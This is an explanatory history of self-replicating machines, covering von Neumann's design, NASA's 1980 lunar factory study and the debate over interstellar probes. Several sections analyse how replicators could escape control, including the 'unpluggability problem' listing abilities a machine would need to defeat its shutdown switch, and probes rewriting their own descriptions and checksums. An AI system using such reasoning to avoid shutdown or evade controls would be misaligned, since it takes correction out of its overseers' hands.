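# Self-replicating machines escaping human control and spreading through space: the artificial-life argument and its later forms

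## What a self-replicating machine is, and the first worries about it (to 1972)

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Bacteria and computer viruses do this, but nobody has yet built a factory or robot that does it from raw materials. Engineers want one because the first machine would supply all the rest at little further cost. The same property worries people, because something that multiplies by itself may go on multiplying after its makers want it to stop. If the copies differ slightly, they may also evolve, as living things do. Since 1980 writers have raised this worry about factories on the Moon, interstellar probes, molecule-sized machines and AI models. Some add that if the machines could cross space, a disaster that began on Earth would have no fixed boundary.

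Most of these arguments go back to a design that the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann's 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, started from a puzzle about reproduction. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves and, over long stretches of evolution, more complex ones. But a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete plan of it and the equipment to carry out the plan, so it should be more complicated than its product. A line of machines building machines should therefore get simpler until it ends. A further, older objection, described by Freitas and Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), is that a machine that copies itself must contain a description of itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description,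 and so on without end.

Von Neumann escaped the regress by using the description twice, in two different ways. He imagined a reservoir in which simple parts float in unlimited numbers: girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld and devices that cut. Among them floats a machine with three units:

- a constructor, A, which reads the description of any machine X and builds X from the floating parts;
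- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which sets the other two going in turn and releases the product.

The description of X, written φ(X), is a chain of parts that works like punched tape. Von Neumann described one version of the process at Illinois in 1949, and *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) develops it at more length. In this version, C first makes B copy φ(X). Then C makes A build X, which uses up one copy. Finally, C attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. (In the 1948 lecture, the building comes before the copying.) If X is A + B + C, the process releases A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, which is exactly what it started from.

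The regress never begins, because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three units, not itself. The copier duplicates this description for the new machine without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language.

Whether such machines multiply depends on how many copies of the description B produces. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that if B turns one description into two, the constructor uses up one, the offspring takes the other, and the parent has none left, so there is still only one machine that can replicate. If B turns one into three, parent and offspring can both replicate, and the population doubles.

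A machine built this way can evolve without being designed to, because changes in its description can be inherited. Suppose that the machine also carries an extra unit D, which has some job other than copying. A random change in the working parts of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing, and the fault dies with it. A change in the description reaches the offspring, because the constructor follows the altered text and the copier duplicates it. If the altered passage concerns A, B or C, the offspring is probably sterile. If it concerns D, the offspring has a different unit D′, copies itself as well as its parent did, and passes D′ on. Von Neumann called this the normal pattern of an inheritable mutation and expected most random changes to be lethal. In the 1948 lecture, he compared the description to a gene.

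He also thought that machines above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves, a process that "can become explosive", while smaller machines could build only simpler ones. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts, which now looks too high, at least for simulated machines. William Stevens later simulated a programmable constructor with 59,504 parts, 49,152 of them memory, that replicates itself in a world where parts move about and matter is conserved. Von Neumann's constructor was also designed to do more than replication requires, because it can build any machine that someone can describe. Freitas and Merkle quote the criticism that this is "absurdly overkill" if copying is the only aim. Von Neumann only sketched a physical version and put off the question of energy. Freitas and Merkle report that he had not completed the design when he died in 1957.

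### Closure

A machine surrounded by ready-made parts can replicate much more easily than one on a beach or an asteroid. If the parts are close enough to finished machines, replication becomes trivial. A robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot "replicates", and so, in a sense, does a falling domino in a field of standing ones. Von Neumann warned against choosing elementary parts so large that they already do what one wants to explain.

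Closure is the share of a replicator's parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply without outside help. Freitas and Merkle ask whether the system can make every one of its parts, whether it can make enough of each fast enough, and whether it can gather and process the matter, generate the power, and direct the whole operation. A machine with complete closure still takes in ore and sunlight from its surroundings, but it collects them itself.

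Freitas and Merkle cite American industry as an example of complete closure, since as a whole it can make more American industry. Industry includes people, who have to reproduce too, but Freitas and Merkle count any system that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That is reasonable for materials and parts, but it helps little with the question of escape, because an economy that stops without its human operators cannot escape their control.

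Partial closure may be the more realistic aim. Freitas and Merkle report that studies of non-replicating factories in space put attainable materials closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because they cannot make it. Microchips are the main example, because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. At 96% closure a builder ships only one twenty-fifth of the mass, so most of the economic benefit comes well before full closure.

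Owners who supply those last few per cent can control how fast the machine grows. A factory that must import 4% of the mass of everything it builds can add 25 tonnes for each tonne of imports. If its owners send one tonne a year, it grows by 25 tonnes a year however large it is, and if they send nothing, it stops growing. NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating lunar factory treated closure as an engineering problem.

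Software is different because a program's materials, memory and processor time, are ready-made, and it needs only the right instructions to copy itself. Computer viruses, and the digital organisms that researchers breed inside computers, show that complete closure of information is possible. But the computer, the electricity and the people who pay for both come from outside. A software replicator can spread very fast through existing machines, but it can't spread anywhere else unless it gains control of equipment that acts on the physical world. A physical replicator is slower and much harder to build, but it takes the equipment it runs on with it as it spreads.

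### How fast replicators multiply, and how well they copy

When resources are not short, the number of replicators descended from one machine after a time t is

N = 2^(t/T),

where T is the doubling time. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, describe the same growth in words (one machine, then two, four, eight, sixteen) and attach the condition that raw material must be sufficient.

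If a one-tonne machine copies itself and the number of machines doubles every year, there will be 1,024 machines after ten years, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. If the site holds a billion tonnes of usable ore, the ore will run out just before the thirtieth year. Half of it will still be in the ground a year earlier, so someone watching the ore would notice the limit late. In general, starting from one machine of mass m and doubling in number every T years, the machines use up a stock of mass M in T × log₂(M/m) years. Ten times as much ore would last only another 3.3 years. Actual growth would slow down earlier, because machines in the middle of the site would run out of ore nearby and have to travel to the edge.

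The second formula concerns copying. If the description has L symbols, and each is miscopied with probability u independently of the others, then the probability that a copy contains no error at all is

Q = (1 − u)^L,

which for small u is very nearly e^(−uL). This is the copying fidelity. Let L be a billion. With u = 10⁻¹⁰, Q is about 0.905, so roughly one copy in ten contains an error. With u = 10⁻¹², Q is about 0.999, or one faulty copy in a thousand. The gap widens along a line of descent. A description copied thirty times in succession comes through intact with a probability of about 5% in the first case and 97% in the second.

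Even at the better figure of one error per thousand copies, a large population would contain many variants. Growing from one machine to a billion takes about a billion copies, and about a million of those would introduce a new error. Most of the errors would be harmful or have no effect, but a few helpful ones are enough for evolution to occur.

Error checking can change these numbers drastically. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann considered three machines that each err once in 10¹⁰ operations, compare results after every step and follow the majority. The probability that two of the three err on the same step is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, the chance of an error in copying a billion-symbol description falls to 3 in 100 billion, and a billion copyings would have about a 3% chance of producing even one altered description. This is a strong argument against treating mutation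 as inevitable on any practical scale, but it depends on the errors being independent. Majority voting does not protect against a burst of radiation that damages all three stores, or a person who edits the description on purpose. Von Neumann also observed that any system of checking machines has a final checker that no other machine checks.

Too many errors are fatal to evolution as well. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be if selection is to preserve a sequence of symbols. Let σ be the rate at which the original multiplies, divided by the average rate of its variants. The original persists only if

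Qσ > 1, or roughly uL < ln σ.

The original must multiply faster than its variants by enough to make up for the copies it loses to error. Above the error threshold, mistakes accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the original is lost among its variants. If the original multiplies twice as fast as the rest, ln σ is about 0.69, so a description of a billion symbols can be copied with an error rate of up to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per symbol. Both of the cases worked above are below this limit. Machines far above it would be more likely to break down than to become dangerous. For changes that don't affect multiplication, however, σ is 1, so they can accumulate at any error rate above zero.

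### Three ways to lose control

People who fear replicators often have different events in mind. One is runaway growth, in which machines that still follow their original design multiply past the intended limit. This can happen without any copying errors, but it requires that the machines can use matter and energy beyond the limit without help, and that a stop command fails or comes too late. Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote, is a pure case, in which automated factories keep stripping the Earth of minerals after a war because nobody can tell them it is over.

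Evolutionary escape is a loss of control that happens when inherited errors or edits produce variants that spread better than the original. Copies must inherit changes to the machine's description, the error rate must be above zero but below the error threshold, some changes must leave the machine able to copy itself, and there must be enough generations for the better spreaders to take over. The population doesn't have to grow. In a factory with room for only a thousand machines, a variant that copies itself slightly faster can still replace all the others.

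To spread beyond Earth, a self-replicating machine needs a vehicle and must achieve closure at its destination, where the materials and conditions are different. A probe can meet both requirements while working exactly as its designers intended. Neither of the other two events leads to departure from Earth by itself. Bacteria, for example, have multiplied and evolved for more than three billion years without building a vehicle that could leave Earth.

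The three can reinforce one another. Growth means more copying and so more variants, and departure gives the machines new supplies of material and puts them out of easy reach. But a reason to expect one of them is not by itself a reason to expect the others, and the safeguards differ. The guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up in 1999 and 2000 have one principle against replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment and another that discourages evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems. Designers who want useful factories usually regard evolution as a danger to prevent, as Taylor and Dorin note, while researchers in artificial life often want it to happen.

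### Butler, Bernal and Dyson

The worry is older than von Neumann's theory. In June 1863, four years after *The Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. As summarised in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to treat people well as long as they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He also raised the possibility that machines would develop their own reproductive organs. Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, he argued that machines reproducing with human help already have a reproductive system, just as red clover has one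 although it depends on the bumblebee.

Butler thought machines evolved mostly through human selection, as people bought and built better ones. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gave a talk at Cambridge that came closer to the idea of machines escaping human control through evolution. He described machines that make others like themselves, with slight accidental differences, so that those best able to find fuel last longest. Marshall offered this as a thought about the mind and did not warn that such machines might be dangerous.

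The physicist J. D. Bernal introduced the idea of self-replicating machines leaving Earth in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined artificial globes that repair and reproduce themselves and carry generations of people between the stars. According to *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, the globes compete for natural resources, but their colonists' wishes also steer them. Bernal also considered that humanity might split into two species, one joined to its machines and the other returning to a simpler life. He and Butler both doubted that people could keep control of machine evolution unless they gave up developing technology altogether.

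The physicist Freeman Dyson brought the subject closer to engineering in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. Dyson assumed that within the next century people would learn to build an "egg machine" whose offspring would multiply, specialise and work together like the cells of a bird, until they formed an industrial complex able to do economic tasks of any size. He thought this could end poverty but said that, used unwisely, it also offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Because he assumed that the programs and their execution would "remain always under human control", the danger he described came from bad human decisions. He did not consider machines that outgrow their programs or whose programs change when copied. He also does not seem to have considered spaceflight a special hazard, since he listed launching spaceships alongside jobs such as building power stations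 and raising chickens.

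## NASA's self-replicating lunar factory and the question of switching it off (1980)

In the summer of 1980, 18 university teachers and 15 NASA engineers spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California, working out what artificial intelligence and robots could do for space missions. One team developed von Neumann's sketch of a self-replicating machine into a design for a factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories out of lunar soil. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team reasoned that an ordinary lunar factory would eventually run out of ore or wear out, and people would have to go back and rebuild it at great expense, whereas a self-replicating one would build its own successors.

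### The seed factory

The design starts with a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Robots drive out of the lander, level the ground and melt the soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. They set up a circular factory 120 metres across on this floor, under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to chemical plants, which extract the useful elements. Casting machines and lasers make these into parts, which other robots assemble into machines. A central computer, partly buried against radiation, runs the whole site. Waste soil goes back into the pit, and the factory grows outward over the filled ground.

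The team estimated the mass of the chemical plants at between 15 and 76 tonnes, the solar roof at 22 and the paving robots at 12. The whole seed came to between 63 and 146 tonnes and needed between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts of power. The team had partly settled on a seed of 100 tonnes beforehand, because NASA officials had already used that figure in public and it lay between earlier estimates for other replicating factories. For the copying time, it assumed that a seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components in one year. The team called its numbers crude estimates meant to prove a principle.

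The chapter's *Feasibility* section describes a second design, based on work by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In this design, a factory of fixed size builds three complete copies of itself, giving each copy control of its own operations once that copy is finished, and then switches to making products. Each copy does the same, so three generations give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

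### Growth over ten and twenty doublings

The seed needs one year to unpack. If every factory then builds one copy a year, the time T needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + log₂ N.

The team also considered a faster scheme in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. N factories can build it in 1/N of a year, so the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years. The gain is like that from compounding interest continuously instead of once a year. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each of these working years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night.

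The table below gives the numbers after ten and twenty rounds of simple doubling, and the numbers for the faster scheme at the same dates. The last row extends the team's own table by one year.

| Working years (calendar years) | Factories, simple doubling | Mass | Factories, shared work | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (22) | 1,024 | 102,400 tonnes | 33,617 | 3.4 million tonnes |
| 21 (42) | 1,048,576 | 105 million tonnes | about 740 million | 74 billion tonnes |

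The study's best-known claim, that output could reach a million tonnes a year in just ten years, holds only for the shared-work scheme and only if the years are working years. Ten working years take twenty calendar years. With simple doubling, output after the same period would be 51,200 tonnes a year.

The team estimated that about three billion seeds would cover the Moon. Simple doubling would take about 65 calendar years and the faster scheme about 45, but neither formula includes breakdowns or the time needed to haul materials. Two participants, Taneja and Walsh, objected that factories packed side by side on a surface soon enclose one another, after which the total grows only with the square of time. The team replied that transport corridors could keep the inner factories supplied. The objection still seems to apply to the growing disc, which mines only at its rim. When the disc doubles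 in area, its rim gets only about 41% longer, so each tonne of factory receives less soil than before. Sending new seeds to distant sites, which the team also planned, would avoid this problem.

### What the Moon could supply

The team treated closure as a question about matter, energy and information. For matter it calculated an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product:

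R = O / (E × I).

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93% throughout. Lunar soil from the dark plains is 13.2% iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram for its iron. The soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram for its copper. If the factory extracts one element after another from the same soil, the scarcest element determines how much soil it needs in total.

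The amount of soil a factory must mine to copy itself depends heavily on which elements it uses. A factory built from the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need 2,984 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory to reach complete materials closure. The lunar design uses 18 elements and needs 45 tonnes per tonne, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy. Either factory could exceed 90% closure with only 2 to 14 tonnes per tonne. Because the last few per cent multiply the digging by ten to a thousand, Freitas and Gilbreath report that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest.

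The factory must also be able to make parts from the elements it extracts. Its expected imports included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, so the difficulty with chips is manufacturing them, and a good extraction ratio doesn't solve that.

Each machine added to fill a gap may contain parts that the factory cannot yet make. Suppose that every part requires r new parts on average. The full list is then 1 + r + r² + … times as long as the original, or 1/(1 − r) times if r is below one. The list doubles at r = 0.5, grows tenfold at 0.9, and never ends at one or above. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that the list must end, because all existing machines are made from a finite number of kinds of parts by a finite number of operations. That is true, but the machinery needed to make everything on a finite list may still weigh far more than 100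 tonnes. The team did not draw up a full parts list, and conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

### Limiting the population

The team had little time to consider the consequences of its design and offered its discussion as a plan for further study. It thought that a compact machine replicating freely on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, or smother them in its waste, but that on the Moon it would compete with nobody. The team also hoped that replicating habitats would one day spread people among the stars, so that no single disaster could destroy humanity.

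For large factories, the NASA study suggested two controls. One is a cutoff in the stored instructions, which counts generations and ends replication after the last one allowed. It has to count generations as well as copies, because limiting the copies each factory makes doesn't stop the growth. If every factory may build three copies, one factory becomes 88,573 after ten generations, and the eleventh generation adds three times as many as the tenth.

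Random copying errors seem a minor threat to such a counter. If it takes up a thousand bits and each bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of being miscopied, a copy has at most one chance in a billion of receiving a damaged counter. Even after a million copies, the chance that any of them has received one is about one in a thousand. Deliberate changes to the instructions, by people or by the factory's own software, are a more serious worry.

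The other control is a radio signal from Earth that cuts the main power supply of one factory or all of them. The team thought this should be comparatively easy, because a factory generates its power in a central plant, while an animal generates energy in every cell. But the signal works only if the receiver is working and the factory cannot bypass the switch.

The team worried more about smaller machines, of 100 kg to 10 tonnes, because a large population of them might become almost physically impossible to control. The team suggested making these machines sterile when they became crowded, or having them report to a central site for dismantling. If direct control had already failed, predator machines could hunt them. Freitas and Gilbreath report that a steady supply of predators can control an exponentially growing population if the predators destroy machines much faster than the machines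 replicate.

That is true only if the predators start early enough. Suppose the prey multiply at a rate r, and the number destroyed per year rises by a each year as new predators are added. The prey die out only if there are fewer than a/r² of them when the predators start. If the prey double every year and ten predators are added a year, each destroying a hundred machines annually, the limit is about 2,100. If there are more prey than that at the start, the predators never eliminate them, even if they spend no time searching. As the team noted, the predators would need controls of their own, especially if they could replicate.

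### Whether anyone could switch it off

The team doubted that rules of behaviour, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people, could be built into the machines permanently. A machine that can survive and reproduce in unfamiliar surroundings probably has to be able to reprogram itself, so it may find a way round a rule. Putting the rule into fixed circuits would not help much, since a machine that repairs itself can also rewire itself. Leaving those circuits out of the machine's description of itself would not help either. The automata theorist Richard Laing had shown that a machine can reproduce by inspecting its own body, and the same inspection could reveal the circuits. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent replicator. It added, without giving evidence, that such machines could learn right from wrong and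 would probably stick to what is right more faithfully than people do.

The team called the remaining difficulty the "unpluggability problem", and asked what the simplest machine would be that could find and get round a switch placed inside it. It reached no firm conclusion, but thought that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

- to form new concepts;
- to inspect itself;
- to write its own programs;
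- to rebuild or rewire its own body.

A machine lacking even one of these probably could not work out how to prevent its own shutdown. The team left whether all four together would be enough as an urgent question for research.

Withholding one of the abilities would be hard in practice, because a factory that repairs itself for years without human help must already be able to inspect itself and, to some extent, rebuild itself. The team also wanted its factories to resist corrupt commands from outside, and a factory that misclassified the shutdown signal as corrupt would keep running.

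The list also covers only machines that work out how to defeat the switch. A factory with a broken receiver is just as hard to switch off, and needs no intelligence. If the fault comes from an error in the factory's description of itself, its copies inherit the fault. A shutdown signal would then stop all the other factories and leave all the ore to the faulty ones.

The study contains most of this argument in a separate discussion of the "sociobiology of machines", but the team did not connect it with the switch. They noted that a factory which neglected its other work to reproduce would leave more descendants, which would also neglect their work. Factories that helped their relatives and dismantled unrelated factories would spread in the same way. Others might then gain by faking signs of kinship, and still others by detecting the fakes. This is a clear early account of how machines could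 evolve out of human control. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin later drew on the study in their argument about artificial life.

The team made such evolution more likely by design, because it wanted later factories to differ from the first as conditions and human needs changed. Freitas and Merkle took a stricter view in 2004, regarding evolution as highly undesirable in molecular manufacturing machines. They distinguished "replication", which can be fully planned and produce exact copies, from "reproduction", which involves mutation and so leads to evolution. Exact copies would be safer in this respect, but less able to cope with a site that their designers had not foreseen.

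### What the team left untested

The team built nothing, but it proposed starting in a laboratory with a robot arm that would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and load its own program into the copy. The copy would then have to do the same, in what the team called the Fertility Test. In later stages the machine would also make useful products, then work from metal bars and sheets instead of ready-made parts, and finally from raw minerals. In its *Conclusions and Recommendations* the team asked NASA to start this work at once and to have a factory running on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, although the final design would have to wait for the first results. It also asked for more study of the social, political and military consequences.

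The study's growth figures are therefore not based on a working replicator, and the team did not test any of the controls, even in simulation. Freitas and Merkle quote an advocate of self-replicating machines who was told at meetings with robotics managers that the idea was too difficult, would take too long and was unnecessary for the scientific missions the managers had in mind.

### Imported parts as a brake

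The team did not list withholding imports among its controls, although this looks like the strongest one, judging by the team's own figures. At 95% closure, each new factory needs 5 tonnes of parts from Earth. In the tenth round of doubling, 512 factories each build a copy, which takes 2,560 tonnes of imported parts, or about a hundred Apollo payloads. The twentieth round needs 2.6 million tonnes. If Earth withheld these parts, reprogramming could not overcome the shortage unless it also enabled the factory to make them.

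On the same figures, the owners would want to end the dependence, because the import bill doubles with every round, while the cost of developing a lunar plant for the missing parts is mostly paid once. Suppose this development costs as much as the imports for 10,000 factories, and running the plant costs very little. The plant will have paid for itself by the fourteenth doubling. Importing stays cheaper only if making the parts on the Moon costs more per factory than shipping them, however many factories there are. The team expected partial closure at first, but could hardly imagine carrying out its largest projects, such as giving Mars a breathable atmosphere, without complete closure of materials and energy.

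Dependence on imports limits a small, early population of factories, but economic pressure would probably end that dependence unless owners planned to preserve it. They could make it last longer by choosing a light part to import. If each factory needed one kilogram of chips that only a very elaborate plant could make, a million new factories would need just 1,000 tonnes, and making the chips on the Moon would save little money.

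The team considered a similar idea when it discussed selling "mule" factories, which make products but lack some program or process needed for replication. It expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let them replicate, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long. Missing chips would be harder to smuggle than a missing program, because each new factory needs its own chip, while one stolen copy of a program serves every factory. But cutting off the chips would stop only new construction, and existing factories would run until their own chips failed. The owners would also have to be willing to stop the shipments, perhaps after industries had come to depend on the factories' products. The team saw this difficulty, and asked whether people could unplug all the computers they were already using in 1980.

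## The dispute over self-replicating interstellar probes (1980–1985)

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. The owners of a lunar factory could stop it growing by withholding its microchips, but an interstellar probe would need complete closure, the ability to make all its own parts, because a shipment travelling at 30 kilometres a second would take more than 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. A radio command to stop would take over four years. Once the probe has left, its makers therefore have little control over what it or its descendants do.

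In the early 1980s astronomers and physicists argued about self-replicating probes because they wanted to know whether anyone else lives in the Galaxy. The American physicist Frank Tipler claimed that alien probes would be here by now if any other technological civilisation had existed. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman answered that no sensible civilisation would build such probes, because they might consume the Galaxy. This extended an earlier worry about factories on Earth and the Moon to the whole Galaxy.

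### Tipler's argument

Tipler extended an argument that Michael Hart published in 1975. According to *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022), Hart started from the fact that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth now. He considered four explanations for their absence, if they exist elsewhere: they cannot cross interstellar space, they choose not to, they have not had time to arrive, or they came in the past. He found none of these convincing.

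Tipler replaced Hart's travellers with machines. His paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" (1980), together with his later defences of it, makes roughly this case:

1. A species that wants to contact others will eventually build a replicator of about human intelligence, and can send it out on rockets no better than ours.
2. The species pays only for the first few probes, which make all the rest from local material.
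3. The probes can explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years.
4. If evolution on Earth is typical, many civilisations reached our level billions of years ago, so their probes have had plenty of time to get here.
5. No such probe is here.

He concluded that we are the only such civilisation the Galaxy has ever had. He counted every star system old enough to have produced a visitor as a failed trial, which put the chance of success at no more than about one in ten billion per system. Several of his critics pointed out that the argument covers only civilisations that would send probes.

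Tipler also preferred probes to radio, partly because the sender of a probe does not have to guess which frequency the other species uses (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*). Freitas (1983), in *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, likewise judged spacecraft better than radio for exploration and communication.

Much of the early argument was about money. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in the March 1982 issue of *Physics Today*, Preuss and Bolin welcomed Tipler's challenge to Sagan, but most of the other correspondents disagreed with Tipler. The radio astronomer Frank Drake calculated that sending a probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 10²² joules, about as much energy as the United States produced in a century. A slower probe might take 100,000 years to achieve anything, and Drake doubted that anyone would pay for that.

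Tipler replied in the same letters that he had assumed a payload of 1,000 tons travelling at 30 kilometres a second. The probe would brake with its rocket and look for asteroids or comets, which are probably more common and more predictable than planets. The fully fuelled rocket would have to be 10,000 times as heavy as the payload if launched from the outer solar system, and 100,000 times if launched from the Earth's surface. Priced like petrol, the fuel would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. This estimate is useful only if fuel, rather than the replicator itself, is the main expense. Jonathan Katz, another correspondent, thought the argument failed at the replicator, since nobody had shown that a machine could turn rocks into rockets or knew how small a self-sufficient one could be.

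Robert Freitas, later an editor of the NASA study, had published a design for such a probe in 1980. According to Ellery, Freitas started from Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered starship, and added a stage to slow it down at the target. Most of the mass was deuterium and helium-3 fuel mined from Jupiter's atmosphere. The payload was a robotic factory of about 450 tonnes. Freitas allowed it about 500 years to grow to full size after landing, before it built new probes. The lunar seed was supposed to copy itself in one year, but it did not have to produce a starship or its fuel, and it could import its chips.

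Freitas's copying time allows a check on how long the Galaxy would take to fill. If D is the distance across it, d the distance between stops, v the speed and C the time spent copying at each stop, the crossing takes

t = D/v + (D/d) × C.

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and at the local density of stars Ellery gives, 0.004 per cubic light year, they are about six light years apart. With 500 years of copying at each stop, the formula gives these times:

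| Speed | Travelling (million years) | Copying (million years) | Total (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s | 1,000 | 8 | about 1,000 |
| 100 km/s | 300 | 8 | about 310 |
| a tenth of light speed | 1 | 8 | about 9 |

Tipler's estimate of 300 million years fits a probe speed of 100 kilometres a second, which Drake attributed to him, better than the 30 kilometres a second Tipler said he had used. In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler said only that the Galaxy would fill in less than a billion years, and that Sagan's calculations agreed. The difference matters little to his argument, because the Galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

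### The reply that nobody would dare

Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 with "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (solipsism is the belief that only oneself exists). According to the summary on the website Centauri Dreams, they compared self-replicating probes to viruses and argued that the probes would endanger their makers and every species they met. They reasoned that such probes, if built, should by now have consumed much of the Galaxy's raw materials. Since this has not happened, they inferred that any civilisation able to build the probes sees the danger and refrains.

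*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes the event they feared as a mutation. It might turn the probes against their makers' world, or it might remove the limit on their reproduction, so that they eventually converted all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a similar case in his 1981 letter to *Physics Today*. He expected cosmic rays to alter the probes steadily until some competed with their makers for raw materials or returned to destroy them.

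Probes could multiply out of control even if they copied themselves perfectly, so more accurate copying would help only against probes evolving to escape control. Tipler's own plan involves neither runaway growth nor escape. Putting one probe at each of 100 billion stars takes the equivalent of only 37 doublings, after which the probes can stop copying themselves.

Sagan and Newman reached their alarming result by assuming much faster replication than Tipler did. Later papers repeat a figure of about 10⁴⁷ probes after some 150 generations. If each generation doubles the population, 150 generations produce about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ probes, and reaching 10⁴⁷ takes about 156. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the Galaxy doesn't contain enough matter to build either number. If each probe weighs 1,000 tonnes and the Galaxy contains 100 billion stars like the Sun, the probes would use up all the matter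 in the stars after 117 doublings.

Travel would slow the growth long before that. At Freitas's 500 years per doubling, 117 doublings take about 59,000 years. In that time a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cover 5,900 light years, so its descendants could reach less than 2% of the Galaxy's disc. A probe moving at 30 kilometres a second would only just have reached the next star. Faster copying can strip each star system sooner, but the time needed to reach the rest of the Galaxy depends mostly on the speed of the ships and any long stops between flights. The Galaxy would therefore last for millions of years at least, though the probes would strip their makers' own system first.

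### Forbidding faulty copies

Tipler had conceded in his 1980 paper that probes might mutate. According to Wiley, Tipler argued that, unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead, so they can build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from working at all. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number computed from the description, which the new probe would recompute and compare with the original before starting up.

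The numbers support Tipler's case if errors occur at random. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copies. If von Neumann's three machines vote on every step, the whole programme should produce about three altered descriptions, most of them either harmless or fatal to the probe. Adding a few more machines to the vote would make even three unlikely.

Wiley also compares the probes with cells. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many copies as the probes would make, and many people never get cancer. He infers that the risk of a runaway "cancer" among the probes is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even without any engineering that improves on biology.

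This comparison is less reassuring than it seems. The body can destroy faulty cells, while a faulty probe may be light years from the nearest healthy one. Wiley also expects many civilisations to send probes, and his estimates imply between 10,000 and 100 billion missions. If a person's lifetime risk of cancer is about 40%, the comparison implies about four runaway cases across a million missions that each filled the Galaxy, and one might be enough. Engineers would therefore have to prevent runaway replication far better than biology does. Wiley thinks they could, and he is probably right about random errors.

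Deliberate changes are harder to prevent. Tipler's probe has about human intelligence and must cope with places its designers have never seen, so it may well be able to rewrite its own description and compute a new checksum to match. Wiley expects intelligence to make the probes safer, because a brilliant probe would recognise a dangerous offspring. He argues that if we cannot imagine wise and brilliant humans spreading like a cancer, we should not expect it of the probes. This argument depends on the probes being wise as well as clever, and staying so over the roughly 17,000 generations it takes to cross the Galaxy in steps of six light years. The NASA team had concluded that nobody could guarantee that an intelligent replicator would behave well even in the first generation.

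Tipler later weakened his own answer. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that an intelligent machine is a person, and that restricting its reproduction because it is made of metal is as wrong as restricting a human's because of skin colour. This argument would rule out a limit on the number of healthy copies, though perhaps not a ban on faulty ones, which is meant to prevent damage. Without a limit on healthy copies, the probes could multiply out of control even if none of them mutated.

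### Whether everyone would refrain

Sagan and Newman's explanation fails if even one civilisation builds the probes early enough and lets them go. Suppose that n civilisations have arisen and each, independently, has a probability p of launching probes that fill the Galaxy. The probability that none has done so is

(1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn).

Wiley reports that common estimates of the total number of civilisations rarely fall below 10,000. If each of 10,000 civilisations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching self-replicating probes, the chance of silence would be only about 1 in 20,000. For silence to be as likely as not, no more than about one civilisation in 14,000 could be reckless enough to launch them.

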